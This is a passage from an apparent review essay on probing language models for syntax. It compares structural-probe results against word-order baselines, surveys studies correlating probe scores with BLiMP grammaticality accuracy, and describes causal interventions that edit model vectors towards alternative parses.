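Layer 0 contains nothing about the neighbours, so its scores show how well a classifier can do by guessing common word pairs. Later layers score higher, which shows that their vectors contain information about nearby words. The scores probably understate how much, because a classifier that recovers *dogs* instead of *dog* is marked wrong, though either word would be almost equally useful for parsing.

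Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that the usual baselines cannot rule out their hypothesis. Random word vectors and layer 0 contain no information about neighbouring words, so a trained network would beat them even if it only copied those words. Control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label, only measure how well a probe memorises. Untrained networks mix in neighbouring words, but a trained network might compress them better or keep more useful ones.

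For recurrent networks, the evidence is less favourable to the hypothesis than this suggests. Zhang and Bowman found that untrained LSTMs preserved the identity of nearby words better than trained ones. If a tree probe needed only an exact copy of the neighbours, Proj0 should have done at least as well as ELMo. ELMo's advantage must therefore come from something other than a more exact copy, but it could still come from a more usable one, for instance if similar neighbours get similar codes, so that what a probe learns about *the dog* carries over to *the cat*.

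The comparison with random weights is weaker for BERT. Random attention is nearly uniform, so an untrained BERT's vectors should contain little about particular neighbours, whereas the next word can be identified from the trained vectors 62% of the time. So some of BERT's gain over random weights could come from copying information about neighbouring words. A better baseline would give the structural probe the static vectors of each word and its neighbours, joined into one vector, much as Tenney and colleagues did for labelling tasks.

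Copying might also explain why probes for different tasks do best at different layers. In BERT-base, a word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, while words two or three positions away are easiest to recover from layers 5 and 6. Part-of-speech probes tend to peak in early layers and tree probes in the middle layers. Many researchers interpret this pattern as a progression from simple to complex grammar, but Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that it would also arise if each task needed a different amount of context.

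### What a simple probe can do with a copy

Kunz and Kuhlmann tested the usual reply, that a sufficiently simple probe could not learn to parse, by shrinking their probes from 64 hidden units to one and, separately, cutting the training data from 4,096 examples to 64. The probes either labelled the relation between a word and its head or decided whether one word was the head of another. If BERT's middle layers encoded syntax in a form that was easy to extract, tighter limits should have increased their lead over layer 0. Instead, the lead nearly vanished with very few hidden units. With up to 1,024 training examples for labelling and 512 for finding heads, layer 0 did better than layer 6.

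This is weaker evidence against encoded syntax than it looks. The paper suggests that probes first learn simple cues, such as the fact that *the* is a determiner, and layer 0 represents individual words most clearly. Results with little data also depend on more than the information in the vectors. Joining each of ELMo's layer 0 vectors to a copy of itself adds no information, yet it moved layer 0 ahead of layer 1 at up to 2,048 examples. With all the training data, the duplication made almost no difference (72.9% against 72.7%), and layer 1 was far ahead at 85.7%.

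The structural probe has a stricter limit than these classifiers, because it has no hidden units at all. Suppose that each vector consists of exact copies of the static vectors x of the word and its three neighbours on either side. The matrix B then splits into seven parts, one for each offset k from −3 to 3, and the predicted distance is

d(i, j) = ‖Σ_k B_k (x_(i+k) − x_(j+k))‖²

Multiplying this out gives terms that each involve only one or two words. The probe can therefore add up how much each pair of words raises or lowers the predicted distance, but it cannot apply a rule that depends on three words jointly. It also cannot use words outside the two windows. If a subject came ten words before its verb, the probe would have to predict the distance without the middle three of the nine words between them.

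Results on Proj0, an untrained network, suggest that this limit matters. Hewitt and Liang's neural probe scored 86.5% on it, while the structural probe scored 59.8%. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn about successes like the neural probe's, since the probe must have learned the syntax itself. The two scores use different metrics, but the context-only hypothesis is clearly a bigger problem for neural probes than for linear distance probes.

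Copies also cannot easily explain every edge that the structural probe finds. Many of BERT's gains over the adjacency chain are on edges two or three words long, which fit inside a small window. But BERT-base's accuracy on clausal complements, such as *think*–*needs* in *I think he needs cookies*, hardly falls as the two words get farther apart. The probe also cannot be relying mainly on familiar word pairs, since most of multilingual BERT's gain remains when nonsense replaces the content words.

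The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as syntax. In *the old dog*, the vector of *the* contains part of the tree if it records that *the* belongs with *dog*, but only information that could help to infer the tree if it records that the next word is *old*. A trained vector may well contain something in between, such as the parts of speech of nearby words, weighted by how likely each is to be the head. Kunz and Kuhlmann see a continuum between the two and conclude that probe scores show only how easily a task can be learned from the vectors. Pimentel and colleagues' information-theoretic objection leads to much the same conclusion. In 2022 Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed a measure of information gain, which *Derivational Probing* groups with conditional probing as a way to quantify what context adds. Such measures still do not separate syntax from other useful information about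 context.

### Experiments that hold word order fixed

An experimenter can compare sentences for which word order gives the same prediction, instead of subtracting a word-order baseline. Yuanhao Chen and Peter Chin do this in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They trained structural probes on ordinary treebank sentences for 13 decoders from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then used the probes to measure the distance between the subject and verb of the inner clause in 1,000 sets of three questions.

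| Question | Positions apart | Tree distance | Change in probe distance from the bare clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare: *What did she see him eat?* | 1 | 1 | – |
| Finite: *What did she think he ate?* | 1 | 1 | −0.10 to −0.29 |
| Infinitival: *What did she expect him to eat?* | 2 | 1 | +0.08 to +0.31 |

The last column gives the range across models of each model's median change over the layers with a significant effect. In all 13 models, both effects had the direction shown at a majority of layers. The effects are modest compared with the probe distances in bare clauses, which average about 2 to 3.

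Word order could explain the longer distance in the infinitival clause, where *to* separates the two words, but not the shorter distance in the finite clause. Chen and Chin explain both distances with Minimalist syntax, Noam Chomsky's theory in which grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations can reach only its outer edge. A finite clause is a phase that the other two clauses lack, and it contains both *he* and *ate*. Chen and Chin assume that words in the same completed phase have more similar representations.

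In Chen and Chin's analysis, the edge of a smaller phase also separates the subject from the verb in both the infinitival and the finite clause, which increases the distance between the two words. The distance shrinks in the finite clause only if the shared phase has a larger effect than this separation. Phase theory is about grammatical operations, not vectors, so it does not by itself determine which effect is larger. Chen and Chin accept that phases are only one possible account of their result.

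A simpler explanation is that the words differ. *He* is almost always the subject of a verb, often the next word, while *him* is usually an object. A probe on static vectors could place *he* closer to *ate* than *him* to *eat* without using the rest of the sentence. Three of the seven inner subjects, including *the student*, have the same form in every clause, but the verb still changes. Chen and Chin report no results for an untrained network. Running their test on one, and on layer 0, would show how much of the effect comes from the words alone.

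To check whether the outer verb was responsible, they used *expect* with both the finite and the infinitival clause (*What did she expect he ate?*). The infinitival distance was still longer in all 13 models. But these two clauses differ in word order, and the finite distance was no longer reliably shorter than the bare one, with a positive median change in four models. So no comparison of the inner subject and verb keeps both the outer verb and the word order the same.

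Their measurements of *what* and the inner subject offer a cleaner comparison. In *What did she see him eat?* and *What did she expect him to eat?*, *what* and *him* are the same words in the same positions. A decoder computes each word's vector from only that word and the words before it, so only the outer verb can change the distance between *what* and *him*. The distance was longer after verbs like *expect* at most of the significant layers in ten of the 13 models. A word-and-position baseline would predict no difference. Their parser assigned a shorter path to some of the infinitival questions, which should have worked against this result.

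Chen and Chin also changed the outer verb inside the network. They ran a model on one question and, in an early layer, replaced the vector of *expect* with the vector of *think* from a matching question, leaving the input words unchanged. If the probe distances depend on the kind of clause the verb introduces, this swap should increase the distance between *what* and the inner subject and reduce the distance between the inner subject and its verb. The reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes went in the predicted direction in eight of the 13 models, and at least one of the two swaps worked as predicted in 11. Swapping verbs of the same class, such as *think* and *believe*, had no consistent effect.

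This rules out differences in the visible words of the inner clause as the whole explanation. It does not rule out the context-only hypothesis. The outer verb stands right before the inner subject, or one word further away if the subject is *the student*, so a copy of a neighbouring word would change in the same swap. But the contrast between the two kinds of swap suggests that the vectors reflect a grammatical property of the verb, the kind of clause that can follow it. This is good evidence that the vectors contain grammatical information beyond word order, but it falls well short of evidence for phases.

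### Do better trees go with better grammar?

None of this shows that a network uses the information a probe finds. One reason to doubt that it does is that a network trained on text with shuffled word pairs kept a nearly normal tree-probe score but did much worse on verb agreement. Agarwal and colleagues tested the connection between probe scores and performance across 32 normally trained models (21 decoders, seven encoders and four encoder-decoders) that had between 14 million and eight billion parameters.

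They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, such as *The guests who conceal every waiter donate* and *The guests who conceal every waiter donates*. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They trained three linear probes on newspaper text: the structural probe, a variant that rotates the vectors and then rescales each dimension, and a probe that picks each word's head. They then tested whether a model's probe score on the grammatical sentences predicted its accuracy on the pairs.

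| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural (UUAS) | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated structural (UUAS) | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head choice (UAS) | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

With a slope of 0.133, a model whose UUAS is ten points higher would score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP on average. None of the slopes differs significantly from zero, and the probe scores explain at most about 5% of the variation between models. For subject–verb agreement, where a tree should be particularly useful, the structural probe's slope was slightly negative.

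The two structural probes significantly predicted accuracy on only one of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena, anaphor agreement, which covers words such as *herself*. They accounted for 27% and 36% of the variation in accuracy on it. This may be a coincidence, because the control probe for GloVe distances, which should reflect nothing about a sentence's structure, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms.

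Agarwal and colleagues also looked at single edges. Linking the verb to *guests* rather than *waiter* should help a model choose between *donate* and *donates*. On four difficult sets of pairs, they checked whether the probe found the relevant edge in the same cases in which the model preferred the grammatical sentence. On three of the four, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, which is about what unrelated outcomes would produce. For example, if a probe finds 60% of the edges and a model passes 60% of the pairs, the outcomes would match by chance in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases.

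Whole trees were hardly more informative. Only eight of the 67 sets had at least five models whose average UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they got right than on the pairs they got wrong.

Subtracting the word-order baseline from the probe scores would not change the slope. This baseline, the adjacency chain, scores the same on a given set of sentences whichever model is being probed, so subtracting it would lower all 32 scores equally. Subtracting the score of each model's untrained version could change the slope, but Agarwal and colleagues did not train probes on untrained networks.

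The comparison between models has limited power, however, because it had only 32 data points and overall BLiMP accuracy ranged only from about 78% to 86%. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30 for the structural probe's slope. Ten extra points of UUAS could therefore go with up to three extra points on BLiMP, a large share of the roughly eight-point range between models. The tests on single edges and sentences are stronger evidence because they do not depend on differences between models.

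The results show that UUAS is a poor substitute for a grammar test, but not that networks make no use of syntax. Every model might use the trees it encodes, while differences in BLiMP accuracy come from something else, such as knowledge of rare words. A model might also pass the subject's number directly to the verb without relying on the distances that a structural probe measures. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative finding makes the question of causal use premature, but a missing correlation between models cannot show whether any one of them uses the syntax it encodes.

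### Changing the tree inside a network

A direct way to test whether a model uses the encoded tree is to change the tree and see whether the output changes. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) did this with ambiguous sentences in *What if This Modified That?*. In *The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling*, the missing verb could be *were* if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, or *was* if *the dog* begins a new clause.

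The experimenters ran BERT-large up to a chosen layer and applied a trained probe to the vectors. Keeping the probe fixed, they adjusted the vectors in small steps until its predicted distances nearly matched those of one of the two parses. The rest of the network then processed the edited vectors and predicted the missing word. If BERT uses the same information as the probe, the first parse should make *were* more likely and the second should make *was* more likely.

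This happened with distance probes, most clearly with a three-layer one. Edits towards the first parse made plural words significantly more likely than edits towards the second when made at any layer from 4 to 21. Results were similar for a second set of sentences, such as *When the dog scratched the vet … ran*, where edits towards one parse made adverbs such as *suddenly* more likely and edits towards the other favoured a new subject such as *they*. Edits made with a depth probe had no consistent effect.

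Word order and word identity cannot explain these results, because both parses contain the same words in the same order, so the adjacency chain and the majority tree would be the same for both. The experiment shows that BERT's predictions respond to tree-like information in its vectors, but because the experimenters supplied the parse, it does not show how often BERT computes the right tree by itself.

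The same edits had little consistent effect on a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, which suggested that this model did not use syntax. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) showed that the probe could explain this result. If a vector contains two copies of the same tree, the network may use one while the probe reads the other. Editing through the probe then changes only the copy it reads, so the output stays the same even though the network uses syntax.

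They found signs of such duplication in BERT-base. The first half of each vector contained an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the tree (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the second half contained 2.6. The whole vector contained only 2.7, so the two halves must largely repeat each other.

Their solution was the dropout probe, which receives a different random part of each vector at every training step and so has to learn from all the copies. Edits made with these probes changed the question-answering model's answers. Given *I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?*, the model became more or less likely to include the men, depending on the parse. Edits made with depth probes now also affected the original BERT. But dropout made the probes worse at recovering trees, so a higher tree score does not necessarily mean that a probe uses the same information as the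 network. This could be one reason UUAS predicts grammatical behaviour so poorly.

Editing the vectors towards the correct parse tree raised the model's F1 on 288 questions about sentences such as *The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green*, where the verb *were* shows that the keys are green. The model could evidently use a better tree than the one it had computed.

Two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another showed no such effect. Edits never changed their probabilities by more than one percentage point in the main test. But both models answered "yes" to every question in that test even before the edits, so the test was poorly suited to detecting a change. The second model had 99% accuracy on another set of questions, and edits did not significantly change that.

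Later studies extend this work to decoders. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained probes to recover the unfinished parse at each point in a sentence. The probes predicted which reading of an ambiguous opening a model preferred, and using them to edit the model's representations steered its behaviour. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) reports shared internal structure across constructions in which a phrase such as *what* appears away from its usual position. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends such interventions to several languages and uses random labels as a control, similar to the control tasks used for probes.

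*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest to a word-order baseline for interventions. Its method approximates a network's internal vectors as combinations of parts, each representing an item in a particular role. Roles based only on linear position, counted from both ends, gave reasonably good approximations, so the approximations alone don't show that the networks encode much more than word order. Editing the vectors to make sentences passive or change a verb's tense gave clearer evidence. These edits were highly accurate when they followed sentence structure, but had low accuracy when they followed only linear order.
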